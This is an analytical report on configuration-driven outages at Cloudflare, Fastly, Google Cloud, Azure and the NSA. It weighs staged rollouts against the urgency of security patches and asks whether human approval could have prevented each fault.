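Cloudflare handles web traffic for other companies. A visitor to a customer's website connects to a nearby Cloudflare server, which blocks attacks, serves stored copies of pages when it can, and passes other requests to the customer's machines. To do this, the server needs the customer's settings, such as which visitors to block and where those machines are.

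Cloudflare keeps a copy of the settings on every server, because looking them up in a central database each time would be slow, and every website would fail if the database did. Plouviez describes in *Introducing Quicksilver* how the company keeps the copies up to date. One data centre collects all the changes and numbers them in order. A few top-level machines hold this numbered list, intermediate machines fetch new entries from them, and the servers fetch entries from the intermediate machines. If a server receives change 24 straight after change 22, the gap shows that change 23 is missing.

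These precautions give every server the same settings, but they don't test whether a setting is harmful. In 2019, the system carried about 350 changes a second, and 99% of them reached every machine worldwide within about 2.3 seconds. People could not approve each of those changes, which added up to about 30 million a day. Most presumably came from customers and affected only their own websites, but Cloudflare's teams used the same system for settings that affected everyone.

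In the simple model of harm, a half-hour response takes almost 800 times as long as the 2.3-second spread. ThousandEyes' *Microsoft Azure Front Door Outage Analysis* (2025) points out that duplicate data centres don't help either when they all take their settings from the same source. Companies run duplicates so that a power cut or broken cable disables only one data centre.

### Slow code and fast settings

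According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), the company released new software first to its own employees' traffic, then to free users and then to growing shares of its other customers. The system could automatically undo a release if something looked wrong at any stage. Cloudflare had not applied this method to configuration changes.

Microsoft's Azure Front Door, a rival to Cloudflare's service, had a similar gap between how fast software and settings spread. New software took two to three weeks to reach the whole network, while customers' settings took five to ten minutes (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025, *Azure Front Door*), so the settings spread at least 2,000 times as fast.

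The companies had good reasons to make changes quickly. A customer who blocks an attacker wants the block to work everywhere at once, and Microsoft's engineers say the whole industry expects this to take five to ten minutes. CrowdStrike sent out its content files immediately because security companies race to protect customers from newly discovered weaknesses. Google needed its limits on customers' usage to be the same in every region.

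Companies also seem to have considered settings safer than code because a new setting leaves the program unchanged, but it can make the program run instructions it has never run in live use. Some of the speed was unnecessary. Microsoft was already releasing attack signatures and lists of suspicious addresses in stages, with waits totalling more than 12 hours, even though these sound at least as urgent as many customers' settings.

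### An approved firewall rule

On 2 July 2019, a new firewall rule took down most of Cloudflare's network. The rule was meant to detect cross-site scripting, an attack that plants malicious code in a web page. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) records how the rule was approved and released. An engineer added it to the firewall's code at 13:31 UTC, after it had passed review. It then passed the automated tests, and the release began automatically at 13:42. Cloudflare's written procedure let firewall rules go worldwide at once, even when they weren't urgent. This rule was released in a trial mode, in which it would count suspicious requests without blocking them.

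The rule contained a regular expression, a pattern for finding text. Part of the pattern amounted to "anything, then anything, then an equals sign". To check text against it, a server may have to try many ways of dividing the text between the two "anythings". In Graham-Cumming's simplified example, checking "x=x" takes 23 steps, but adding 19 more x's to the end raises this to 555. Real web requests can be much longer, and the rule used up the processing power of every server that handled web traffic.

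Trial mode made no difference, because a server still had to run the rule to see what it would match. The tests checked whether the firewall caught attacks and let ordinary requests through, but not how much processing power it used. A few weeks earlier, Cloudflare's engineers had mistakenly removed a safeguard against runaway patterns during work to make the firewall use less processing power.

The network lost about 80% of its traffic. The first alert came three minutes after the release, and engineers at first suspected an attack. By 14:00 they had traced the problem to the firewall. They then struggled to log in to their control panel because the login service had also failed, and some had lost their access because they rarely used the panel. At 14:07 they switched the firewall off worldwide, and traffic was back to normal two minutes later.

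Cloudflare ended the outage in 27 minutes, which is good by industry standards but was far too late to limit the number of servers affected. The company promised to release firewall rules in stages from then on, except during active attacks, but the promise did not cover other kinds of configuration.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Six years later, a different kind of file caused Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019. Cloudflare's Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a program instead of a person. The model relies on a list of "features", or traits of a request. Bots change their tactics quickly, so Cloudflare's software built a new feature file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network. These 288 files a day went out under what amounted to a standing approval.

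#### From a permission to a crash

The trigger was a change to the database that supplied the file. According to Cloudflare (2025), the data sat in underlying tables on many machines, and users normally reached it through a second set of tables that combined them. Users could already read the underlying tables, but the database left these out when users requested a list of its tables and columns. At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare began making this access explicit so that it could apply limits to each user separately, making one user's bad query less likely to affect others. The company has not said who approved the change.

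The program that built the feature file queried the database for the columns of a table with a particular name, but did not specify which set of tables to look in. After the change, the query returned the columns of the underlying tables as well as the original list, so many features appeared more than once.

The file normally held about 60 features, and the software on Cloudflare's servers could accept up to 200. The software reserved memory for 200 features in advance, which made it faster and kept it from using too much memory. The bad file had more than 200. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but going from about 60 features to more than 200 would have more than tripled it.

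The software had no code for handling an oversized file, so it crashed and visitors saw error pages. Older versions kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also turned away real people. Like the preset limit on Optus's routers, the 200-feature limit did great damage because every machine reached it at once.

#### A gradual change with sudden effects

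Cloudflare was changing the permissions gradually, one part of the database at a time, which would normally have contained a fault. But the program ran its query on a different part of the database each time, and the resulting file went to every server.

Suppose Cloudflare had updated a tenth of the database. In an ordinary staged rollout, about a tenth of users would then see the fault. Here, about one file in ten would be bad, but that file would go to the entire network until a good one replaced it five minutes later. The gradual release therefore made the fault intermittent but did not limit how much of the network it reached.

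Cloudflare's network kept failing and recovering by itself, which misled the engineers. A bad release usually causes failures continuously until someone removes it, but waves of attack traffic might produce this pattern. The company had already been worried about a recent series of very large attacks. By coincidence, its status page, which it hosted on another company's equipment, went down at about the same time, and some engineers took this as a sign that someone was attacking both.

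| Time (UTC) | Minutes since first errors | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11:05 | −23 | Permission change begins |
| 11:28 | 0 | Customers' visitors see the first errors |
| 11:31 | 3 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | 97 | Engineers route two internal services around the failing software |
| 13:37 | 129 | They are confident that the feature file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | 176 | They stop the creation of new files |
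| 14:30 | 182 | A good file reaches the whole network, and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | 338 | All services work normally |

Detection took three minutes, but finding the cause took about two hours. For much of that time, engineers focused on an internal storage service that was failing only because it depended on the crashed software. Once they had a working file, they used the same fast system that had spread the fault to send out the repair, and most traffic recovered within six minutes.

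ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) found that some customers began bypassing Cloudflare and sending visitors directly to their own servers at about 11:48, when Cloudflare publicly acknowledged the problem. The social network X did the same at around 13:40 and became reachable again, although its network delay from Tokyo rose from about 1 millisecond to 112. While bypassing Cloudflare, customers also lost its protection against bots and attacks.

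### Settings that triggered faults in newer code

Fastly, another company that delivers websites, had a worldwide outage on 8 June 2021 after a customer changed its own settings. Rockwell, in *Summary of June 8 outage*, writes that Fastly had begun releasing software with a hidden bug on 12 May. The customer's change was valid, but it happened to meet the conditions that triggered the bug, and about 85% of Fastly's network began returning errors.

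The customer was authorized to change its own settings and had no way of knowing that they could affect anyone else. Fastly could hardly have asked a person to approve every such change, and a reviewer would have seen a valid setting. The company's monitoring detected the outage within a minute. Engineers found the setting after 40 minutes and disabled it, and 95% of the network was working normally 49 minutes after the outage began. The engineers started releasing a permanent fix for the bug that evening.

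Google Cloud failed in a similar way on 12 June 2025. Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), traces the fault to Service Control, a system that checks whether each customer's request is authorised and within its usage limits. On 29 May, Google had added code for a new kind of check. It released the code region by region, but the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived, and none did during the rollout.

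Two weeks later, a policy with blank fields entered the database, which copied it worldwide within seconds. The new code could not handle the blanks, and Service Control crashed in every region. Google's report does not identify who authorised the policy. An earlier notice, summarised in thenote.app's *Google Cloud Service Health Updates* (2025), attributed the outage to an "invalid automated quota update", so perhaps no person approved that policy.

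Google's engineers began working on the failure within two minutes and found the cause within ten. They had already built an off-switch for the new check, but they needed 40 minutes from the start of the failure to get it to every region. The largest regions took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover, because so many restarting programs overloaded the policy database.

A feature flag keeps new code switched off until engineers turn it on, first for internal projects and then one region at a time. Google said a flag would have exposed the fault before it reached customers. Google also promised to spread globally shared data in steps, even when there are business reasons to copy it instantly. That would help with faults in code that nobody had thought to put behind a flag.

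### A staged release that missed the fault

Microsoft released Azure Front Door's configuration in stages, but this did not prevent a worldwide outage on 29 October 2025. After each stage, an automatic system checked that the servers were still healthy, but the whole process took only five to ten minutes.

Two different versions of the control plane processed a sequence of changes and together produced data that the servers could not handle safely. Each server loaded the new settings, passed its health checks and later cleared away the old settings. A bug made the servers crash during that clean-up, after the bad settings had gone everywhere.

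The system had also saved the bad settings as the "last known good" version, the copy it kept for automatic rollback. This can happen whenever automatic rollback relies on the same health checks as the release, because if the checks miss a fault, the system can save the faulty version as its safe one.

The public accounts differ on whether the change went through the safety checks. In its preliminary review, quoted in InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage* (2025), Microsoft attributed the outage to an "inadvertent" configuration change and a defect that let it bypass validation. In December, Tiwari and colleagues wrote that the checks had run and passed. The later account is probably right, because it is more detailed and fits the delayed crash. Neither account covers who made the changes or whether anyone approved them.

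Failures began at about 15:45 UTC. According to InfoQ's timeline, Microsoft blocked further configuration changes at 17:30 and began sending out a working version ten minutes later. But each crashed server had to reload hundreds of thousands of customers' settings, which took about four and a half hours. Microsoft declared the problem over at 00:05, more than eight hours after it began.

Microsoft had a smaller failure earlier, on 9 October. The protection system blocked a bad set of data, but engineers then bypassed the system while cleaning up the data by hand. The data spread beyond the canary group and disrupted service, mainly in Europe and Africa. The protection worked when left in place, but a person with enough authority could still bypass it.

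After the second outage, Microsoft made each server finish all its processing before reporting success, and lengthened the release to about 45 minutes. The extra time alone would not be enough, because a release that spread evenly would still reach two-thirds of the servers if people took half an hour to stop it. The main protection is the automatic checks, which can now detect this kind of fault within ten seconds at each stage. Microsoft also planned to run a separate process on every server, called the Food Taster, to test new settings before the programs that serve customers load them.

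### Five outages compared

| Outage | Trigger | Authority | Spread time | Time to main repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, July 2019 | Firewall rule | Review and automated tests, under a procedure that allowed worldwide release | Seconds | 27 minutes |
| Fastly, June 2021 | Customer's valid setting | The customer's own | Not published, but worldwide errors within a minute | 49 minutes |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Policy with blank fields | Unknown, possibly automated | Seconds | 40 minutes for the off-switch, longer in large regions |
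| Azure Front Door, October 2025 | Incompatible data from a sequence of changes | Unknown | Probably 5 to 10 minutes | Over 8 hours |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Database permission change | Unknown for the permission, standing approval for the files | Seconds for each file | About 3 hours |

Repair times vary far more than spread times. Google and Cloudflare, in 2019, could switch off the faulty part without repairing it first, and Fastly could disable a single customer's setting. Microsoft had to rebuild the state of its servers, and Cloudflare's engineers spent most of the November outage looking for the cause.

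Amazon's DynamoDB database service failed in northern Virginia in October 2025 after two automated processes that maintained its DNS records interfered with each other and left an essential record empty. No human change triggered the failure, so an approver had nothing to review.

### Cloudflare's repair programme

Cloudflare had another configuration outage on 5 December 2025, and two weeks later it announced a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small", which it put ahead of all other work. It planned to release configuration in stages, as it already did with software, make its systems handle bad data better, and give engineers quicker emergency access.

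#### The outage of 20 February 2026

One of the programme's changes caused an outage before the work was finished. Some Cloudflare customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, and Cloudflare announces to other networks that it can deliver traffic to those addresses. When a customer wanted to remove a block, Cloudflare's staff did it by hand. The company considered such manual work risky and wrote software to automate it.

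Tuber and Trumic (2026) report in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that the new program was supposed to request only the blocks awaiting deletion from a central database. Its request included the option for this but left the value blank. The database software treated the option as missing and returned every customer's blocks, which the program then began deleting.

The change had passed a code review and initial tests. Both had concentrated on the steps a customer would take to remove a block, and those steps worked. The tests did not cover the program running without a customer's instruction, and the test data was not realistic enough to reveal the problem.

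The program started deleting at 17:56 UTC, and an engineer stopped it at 18:46. In those 50 minutes it withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks, or 22 a minute. At that rate, withdrawing them all would have taken more than three hours. Because the program worked through the list gradually, an engineer responding at ordinary speed saved three-quarters of the blocks.

The program had no automatic check to stop it when customers began to lose service. Staged releases with health checks would have made the automation safer, but Cloudflare had not finished building them for this part of its network when it automated this dangerous task.

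Repair was slow because the program had done different amounts of damage to different customers. Some could restore their own service by switching their addresses back on. About 300 blocks had also lost the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's products, and engineers had to resend those settings to every machine. They finished at 23:03, just over five hours after the first deletions. Tuber and Trumic give a total of 6 hours and 7 minutes, which does not match their timeline.

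Cloudflare then planned a circuit breaker, an automatic control that stops changes when they happen too fast or affect too much. Like the minimum capacity that AWS added to its server-removal tool, this could work even if no one had foreseen the particular mistake. A limit of 50 withdrawals in ten minutes, for example, would have stopped the program in less than three minutes.

#### What Cloudflare changed

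On 1 May 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had completed the programme. Most of its internal configuration changes now go out through a system called Snapstone, which bundles a change into a package, releases it step by step while monitoring the network's health, and reverses it automatically if the signals are bad. Teams can use it for anything from a data file to a single on-off setting.

Cloudflare's servers also now fall back to the previous version when they receive data they cannot read. If there is no previous version, they either let traffic through with fewer features or block it, depending on what engineers chose in advance for each product. For Bot Management, they would let visitors through. Cloudflare expects that if the oversized file of November 2025 went out today, its systems would detect the problem while it affected only a small percentage of traffic. That is reasonable,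 because either the gradual release or the fallback to an old file should contain that fault.

Cloudflare releases some changes gradually and still makes many of them. It now runs separate copies of some services for different groups of customers and updates the free customers' copies first. One such service, which runs customers' own programs, had more than 50 releases in one week.

For emergencies, Cloudflare built backup ways to log in to 18 important internal services, and more than 200 staff practised using them in a drill on 7 April. The company also wrote mandatory engineering rules, one of which bans the programming shortcut that made the software crash in November. AI tools check all new code against the rules and flag possible violations, which a person must review. Cloudflare says earlier enforcement of the rules would have prevented both the November and December outages. In the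 November case, the reviewer would have had to catch the shortcut when engineers wrote the server software, because the later permission change did not break the rule against it.

The announcement concerns Cloudflare's internal changes. In December 2025, customers' changes still reached the whole network within seconds. If they still do, a customer's valid setting could trigger a hidden bug everywhere, as one did at Fastly, though servers that fall back to older settings might limit the damage.

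Staged releases also need protection from events that cause the stages to overlap. Microsoft Azure's *Azure status history* (2026) describes an outage on 30 September 2026 that followed a temporary hold on updates to network gateways, the machines that connect customers' networks to Azure. Microsoft had designed the updates to go out gradually, but when the hold expired, many resumed within a short time. As the gateways restarted, they flooded the control plane with requests for their settings, and an earlier change had already slowed its responses. Some customers lost their connections because the system marked one gateway as healthy too early and then restarted its backup.

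After about 30 minutes without a response, the affected gateways automatically loaded their last working stored settings and reconnected. Microsoft is changing how updates resume after a hold so that they go out in stages again.

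## When is releasing a change slowly the greater danger?

Cloudflare and Microsoft slowed down their configuration changes after those outages, and for most changes an hour's delay does little harm. Security updates are the main exception. An update fixes a flaw that attackers may already know how to exploit, and every machine still waiting for it remains vulnerable. This is why CrowdStrike sent its detection rules to all its customers at once.

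A staged rollout can help attackers, because anyone who gets an early copy of an update can compare it with the old software and work out which flaw it fixes. Hackers now use AI to do this, according to a November 2026 Google report cited in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

### How quickly attackers move

CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) uses attack reports from servers running the security company's software to cover 332 flaws exploited between late 2024 and mid-2026. Attackers exploited 36% of these flaws within a day of publication, another 27% within a week and another 22% within a month. Rapid7, another security company, found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

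An estimated 100,000 healthcare providers use OpenEMR, free software for medical records. The security firm VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in it on 8 November 2026 and set up decoy servers in seven countries. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that the first attacks arrived the next day. The attackers stole database passwords and installed software to keep their access.

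VulnCheck's broader figures are less alarming. Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 flaws for which evidence of attacks first emerged in the first half of the year. Attackers had used 23% of them by the day of publication, down from 29% in 2025, and another 15% within a month, while 30% were more than a year old. But the median delay fell from 120 days to 80, as *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports.

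CrowdSec counts only flaws that attackers can reach over the internet, while VulnCheck also includes those that attackers can exploit only after gaining some access. For a web server, CrowdSec's figures are probably the better guide.

Some attackers don't wait for publication. Kutscher (2026) estimates in *M-Trends 2026* that the mean time to exploit a flaw was minus seven days in 2025, so attacks began on average a week before a fix existed. The mean was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. No release method can protect anyone during that week, but the early start means that attackers are often already at work when the fix arrives, so any further delay is more dangerous.

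Since June 2026, American federal agencies have had 72 hours to fix the riskiest flaws that attackers are exploiting in publicly exposed systems. CrowdSec points out that many attacks start well before that deadline. Still, 72 hours is 432 times as long as a ten-minute trial, which leaves plenty of time for a staged rollout.

### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

In early December 2025, researchers disclosed a critical flaw in React, a popular framework for building websites. CrowdSec saw 887 internet addresses trying to exploit it in the first four days of its count. The daily number peaked at 10,674, eight days after publication.

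Cloudflare's firewall could block attacks on customers who had not yet updated React. Each server held up to 128 kilobytes of a request's contents in memory for inspection, but many React sites accept requests of up to a megabyte. Engineers began raising the limit to match, using the company's gradual release system.

During the rollout, they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. They didn't need the tool at the time and it didn't affect customers' traffic, so they switched it off. For this second change they used the fast global configuration system instead.

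Cloudflare (2025) traces the failure to a bug that had been in its software for many years. Each firewall rule applies an action, such as "block", to the requests it selects. The testing tool relied on a rule with the action "execute", which runs another set of rules. Engineers turned this rule off with a kill switch, which makes servers skip a rule. The servers skipped it correctly, but then looked for the results of the rules it would have run, found nothing and returned an error.

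| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:47 | Engineers switch off the tool |
| 08:48 | The change has reached the whole network |
| 08:50 | Automated alerts arrive |
| 09:11 | Engineers reverse the change |
| 09:12 | All traffic recovers |

The bug affected customers whose sites used Cloudflare's standard firewall rules and ran on the older version of its server software. These sites accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic, and nearly every request to them failed for 25 minutes. The newer version, written in a programming language that prevents this type of error, kept working.

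The engineers followed an established procedure for the kill switch, which had worked in several earlier incidents, but nobody had ever used it on an "execute" rule. Cloudflare has not said who authorised the change or whether a second person reviewed it. A reviewer checking whether the engineers had followed the procedure would have found no violation.

Cloudflare later explained the outage partly by the need to get ahead of attackers, but that is a weak reason for releasing the faulty change everywhere at once. The urgent change, which protected customers, was going out gradually, while the change that broke the network turned off a tool that no customer depended on. Trying the second change on 1% of servers for ten minutes would have delayed the protection very little, and the errors would have appeared almost at once. If those servers carried a typical mix of traffic, the fault would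 have hit about 0.28% of requests for at most ten minutes, or 250 times fewer requests than in the actual outage.

Cloudflare was already reviewing the global system after its November outage. After this outage, it stopped all changes to its network until it had better ways to contain and reverse them.

### The flood of fixes in 2026

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws in 2026 by 13 November. Another count gave 97,664, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the current volume to people searching for flaws with AI. Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft alone fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October.

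Attackers exploit few software flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) puts the share at 1.4%, down from 1.9% a year earlier. In a sample of 1,061 flaws found with AI tools, attackers had exploited 14. At 1.4%, an operator that rushed out every fix would make about 70 hurried changes for each one that closed a flaw under attack.

That ratio is rough because it compares newly attacked flaws, some of them years old, with newly published ones, and attackers may still exploit more of this year's flaws. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks both counts, deliberately does not divide one by the other, because the number of published flaws has grown partly as more organisations have been allowed to register them. Still, an operator can reasonably reserve its fastest releases for flaws that attackers are using or are likely to use soon, as the American 72-hour rule does.

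Much of the danger also comes from machines that never get a fix. CrowdSec's list of the 50 most attacked flaws still includes some from 2002, 2012 and 2013. A staged rollout that takes a few hours adds almost nothing to a delay of years.

### The NSA outage of November 2026

On 17 November 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence for the United States, had trouble with NSANet, the internal network its staff use for classified information. The agency blamed "scheduled routine maintenance", according to *DNI responds after government's classified internal network went down* (Toropin and Tucker, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the agency had been patching flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and some systems did not come back up afterwards.

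A source confirmed this explanation to Matishak (2026, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*). The NSA closed its headquarters to most employees that evening and staggered their arrival the next day, because logging in put the heaviest load on the network. The disruption lasted three days, and by 20 November the agency was working under "normal conditions, with exceptions" (Matishak, 2026, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*).

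Someone at the NSA had presumably authorised the maintenance, since it was scheduled, though the agency has not said who. The PHP warning came in October, so the agency had more than two weeks to try the patch on a few systems first. Whether it did so is not public.

#### Did hurried patching cause the other outages?

The NSA's trouble came during a run of outages. As a general explanation, Clayton told CNBC that many organisations were patching and upgrading old systems, and that "there are things like this that happen". Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, also thought the evidence pointed to efforts to secure systems. He blamed AI for revealing flaws so quickly that organisations had to patch them all at once.

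There is little evidence that most of the other outages were linked to security patching. In *Incidents in the news*, Hochstein (2026) reviewed nine of them and found explicit reports of a link only for the NSA's.

| Organisation | Date in November | Reported cause | Link to security patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | 12 | Hidden defect in a summer network fix, exposed by heavy load | Unclear, since Microsoft did not give the purpose of the fix |
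| FAA | 13 | Incompatible routers | None reported |
| Workday | 13 | Backup site wrote to live databases | None reported |
| Anthropic | 13 | Not reported | None reported |
| United Airlines | 16 | Not reported | None reported |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 | Software bug in the bank's own hardware systems | None reported |
| NSA | 17 | Patches for PHP | Confirmed by officials |
| Apple | 17 | Internal update | Unclear, since Apple did not give its purpose |
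| Marriott | 17 | Not reported | None reported |

Clayton's explanation covered upgrades as well as patches, so it could include the FAA's new router. But a contractor installed that router as part of a long modernisation programme, not as a hurried response to a newly found flaw. The next day, Clayton made a narrower claim to Congress, calling these "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes" (Gooding, 2026, *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*).

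Even for the NSA, the link to AI is not fully established. Grantham-Philips and her co-authors write that AI helped find flaws in PHP, but Matishak reported on 18 November that it was still unknown whether AI or a person had found the flaw behind this outage.

The general argument is still plausible. More flaws mean more patches, which raises *n* in the earlier formula. Having less time to prepare each patch probably raises *p*. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes a software executive who says companies often deploy fixes without fully understanding their effect on connected systems. But nine outages in one week, most with no known link to a patch, can't show that more patches and less preparation have made outages more common. That would take a count of patch-related failures over several years.

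### A ten-minute trial

A staged rollout can still be fast if the first stage is short. Suppose the online shop has a security update for its 10,000 servers. It installs the update on 100 of them, watches them for ten minutes and then releases it to the other 9,900. The wait adds 99,000 server-minutes of exposure, or about 69 server-days.

Suppose attackers are already using the flaw, and each unprotected server has a 1% chance per day of a break-in. The ten-minute wait then adds 0.69 break-ins on average. Suppose also that one update in a thousand crashes every server that installs it. The trial catches such updates, which prevents 9.9 server crashes on average.

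A break-in is usually worse than a crash, because attackers may steal customers' data or move on to other machines. If one break-in does as much harm as ten crashes, the trial adds harm equal to 6.9 crashes and prevents 9.9 crashes. The table also shows a day-long trial and a flaw with only a one-in-70 chance of being attacked.

| Flaw | Length of trial | Extra break-ins | Equivalent in crashes | Crashes prevented |
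|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under attack | 10 minutes | 0.69 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| Under attack | 24 hours | 99 | 990 | 9.9 |
| One-in-70 chance of attack | 10 minutes | 0.01 | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| One-in-70 chance of attack | 24 hours | 1.4 | 14 | 9.9 |

The last column rests on the assumption that a bad update crashes servers within ten minutes. A longer trial would also catch some slower faults, but under active attack, a full-day trial would have to prevent 100 times as many crashes to be justified.

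A formula gives the point at which the trial stops being worthwhile:

**Longest worthwhile trial = (f × C) ÷ (r × B)**

Here f is the chance that the update has a fault the trial would catch, C is the harm from one crashed server, r is the daily chance of a break-in on an unprotected server, and B is the harm from one break-in. The number of servers cancels out because the expected harm from crashes and from break-ins both grow in proportion to it. With the shop's figures, the limit is about 14 minutes for the flaw under attack and about 17 hours for the other flaw.

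These figures are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. If a break-in were as bad as 100 crashes, the limit under attack would drop to less than a minute and a half, and the shop should release the update almost immediately. This partly supports the exception Cloudflare made for active attacks when it promised in 2019 to release its firewall rules in stages. But the exception should cover only the change that stops the attack, because no other change justifies the risk of such a fast release.

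Waiting for a person's approval can delay an urgent fix far longer than a trial does. If the only authorised approver is asleep for eight hours, the shop's servers are exposed for 48 times as long as during the ten-minute trial. In an emergency, an operator could let an engineer release the fix without approval but keep the automatic trial, provided the system stops the release by itself when servers start to fail. The shop could also reduce the risk during the trial by switching off the vulnerable feature or blocking the attack at its firewall. A new firewall rule needs a trial too, because a faulty one can cause an outage, as happened at Cloudflare in 2019.

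### Faults that a short trial would miss

Testing each change on 1% of machines for ten minutes would have exposed CrowdStrike's bad file and Cloudflare's kill-switch bug, since both caused failures almost immediately. It would not have caught the faults at Fastly and Microsoft 365, which did no visible harm for weeks or months. It could also miss an update that might take six hours to crash a server by slowly using up its memory.

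A small sample can also miss unusual machines. If a fault affects only ten of the shop's 10,000 servers, a random group of 100 has about a 10% chance of including at least one of them, and those ten could be the servers that handle logins. At the NSA, only some systems failed to come back up, so a trial would have caught the problem only if it had included systems of that kind and restarted them.

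Other faults depend on how many machines change at once. A hundred restarting servers may log in to a shared database without trouble, while 9,900 could overwhelm it. Widening the release in several steps helps, and even an extra hour or two fits easily within a 72-hour deadline. Health checks may also miss damage that doesn't look like a failure, such as an update that corrupts records or leaves the flaw unfixed.

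When one of these faults appears after a full release, deciding whether to roll back is harder than for an ordinary change, because removing a security update also brings back the flaw it fixed.

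## Could a more careful approver have stopped these changes?

Public accounts confirm a review by a second person in only two of the ten main cases, Cloudflare's firewall rule of July 2019 and its address-deleting program of February 2026. Neither review found the fault. In most of the other cases, the operator has not said whether anyone besides the author looked at the change. The table shows what is known. Response times run from the first harm until people stopped it or restored most service.

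| Case | Authorised change | Authority | What an approver could have seen | Spread time | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | New trading code on eight servers | Unknown for the release; no second person checked the copying | Old code on the eighth server | Immediate on one server, unknown for the other seven | About 45 minutes |
| Amazon S3, 2017 | Removal of a few servers | Engineer's own, under a playbook | The wrong input, before the command ran | About 3 minutes | 4 hours 17 minutes |
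| Cloudflare, July 2019 | Firewall rule in trial mode | Review and automated tests | A pattern that could need a lot of processing | Seconds | 27 minutes |
| Facebook, 2021 | Command to measure capacity | Unknown, apart from an automated audit | Unknown | Unknown, probably minutes | About 6 hours |
| Rogers, 2022 | Deletion of a filter | Unknown, but a low risk rating removed the need for senior approval | The deletion itself | 15 minutes | About a day |
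| CrowdStrike, 2024 | New detection rules | Probably standing approval with an automated check | A rule that used the 21st field | Unknown, at most 78 minutes | 78 minutes to withdraw the file, days to repair computers |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | New database permissions | Unknown | A correct change | Seconds for each bad file | About 3 hours |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Switching off a testing tool | Unknown, under a standard procedure | First use of the kill switch on an "execute" rule | About a minute | 25 minutes |
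| Cloudflare, February 2026 | Program to remove unwanted address blocks | Code review and tests | A request with a blank value | Over 3 hours, had nobody stopped it | 50 minutes to stop it, about 5 hours to repair |
| FAA, 2026 | New router and upgraded circuit | Unknown, probably approved as part of a programme | A standard installation | Unknown | Several hours |

In most of these cases, the fault spread faster than people could respond, so they could have prevented most of the damage only by catching the fault before release.

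### What a second person would have noticed

A fair test gives the approver the tools and documents the company had that day, perhaps half an hour, and no hint of what will go wrong.

A more careful approver would probably have prevented Knight's accident. Anyone comparing the software on its eight servers would have found new code on seven and old code on one, even without knowing what Power Peg was. The SEC thought a written procedure requiring a "simple double-check" could have prevented the accident, provided the second person looked at the servers and not just at the new code.

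At Amazon, a colleague who read the command before it ran would have had a good chance of stopping it. AWS has not published the mistaken input, so it is unclear how obvious the error was. Someone who had just read the playbook would notice 300 typed instead of 30, but might not notice the code name of the wrong group of servers.

At Rogers, whether a second person would have caught the mistake depended largely on their expertise. A generalist could have seen deleting an old filter as tidying up, but a routing specialist would probably have objected, because telecom companies had made similar mistakes for years and the industry had developed standard precautions. Xona Partners also noted that the distribution and core routers came from different manufacturers and differed in some of their default behaviour. The best reviewer would have known both kinds of router, and Xona thought the manufacturers'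 own experts would have been key to auditing the change.

Cloudflare's reviewers missed two visible clues. In 2019, the part of the firewall pattern that used so much processing power was only a few characters long, and it is hard to tell from reading a pattern how many steps a server will need to check it. In 2026, the blank value looked harmless unless the reviewer knew that the database software would treat it as no value. A more careful reader might have caught either mistake, but measuring the rule's use of processing power or running the deletion program on realistic data would have been more dependable.

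Before the December 2025 outage, a second person could have asked whether anyone had ever used the kill switch on an "execute" rule. But Cloudflare does not mention any step in its procedure that would have prompted the question.

Even a careful reviewer would probably have missed the problem with CrowdStrike's file. CrowdStrike says its engineers wrote rules in a program whose screens were based on the template's definition, so a colleague who opened the new rule there would presumably have seen 21 valid fields. To object, the colleague would have had to know from the sensor's code that the sensor supplied only 20 values.

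Cloudflare's permission change of November 2025 was correct in itself. A reviewer could have foreseen the outage only by connecting the change to the query that generated the feature file and to the servers' limit on that file's size. According to Cloudflare, the query relied on an old assumption about what the database would return. Someone reviewing a permission change would not normally check for that.

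The FAA's approvers had even less information. The day after the ground stop, Berger and Rose (2026) reported in *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade* that early investigations pointed to a contractor's work on old equipment at a remote location. Two days later, officials were still considering user error, an installation problem or a faulty router, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). L3Harris did not publicly blame incompatible routers until 30 November. If the fault was this hard to identify after it had grounded the country's flights, an approver could hardly have found it in the plan for a routine installation.

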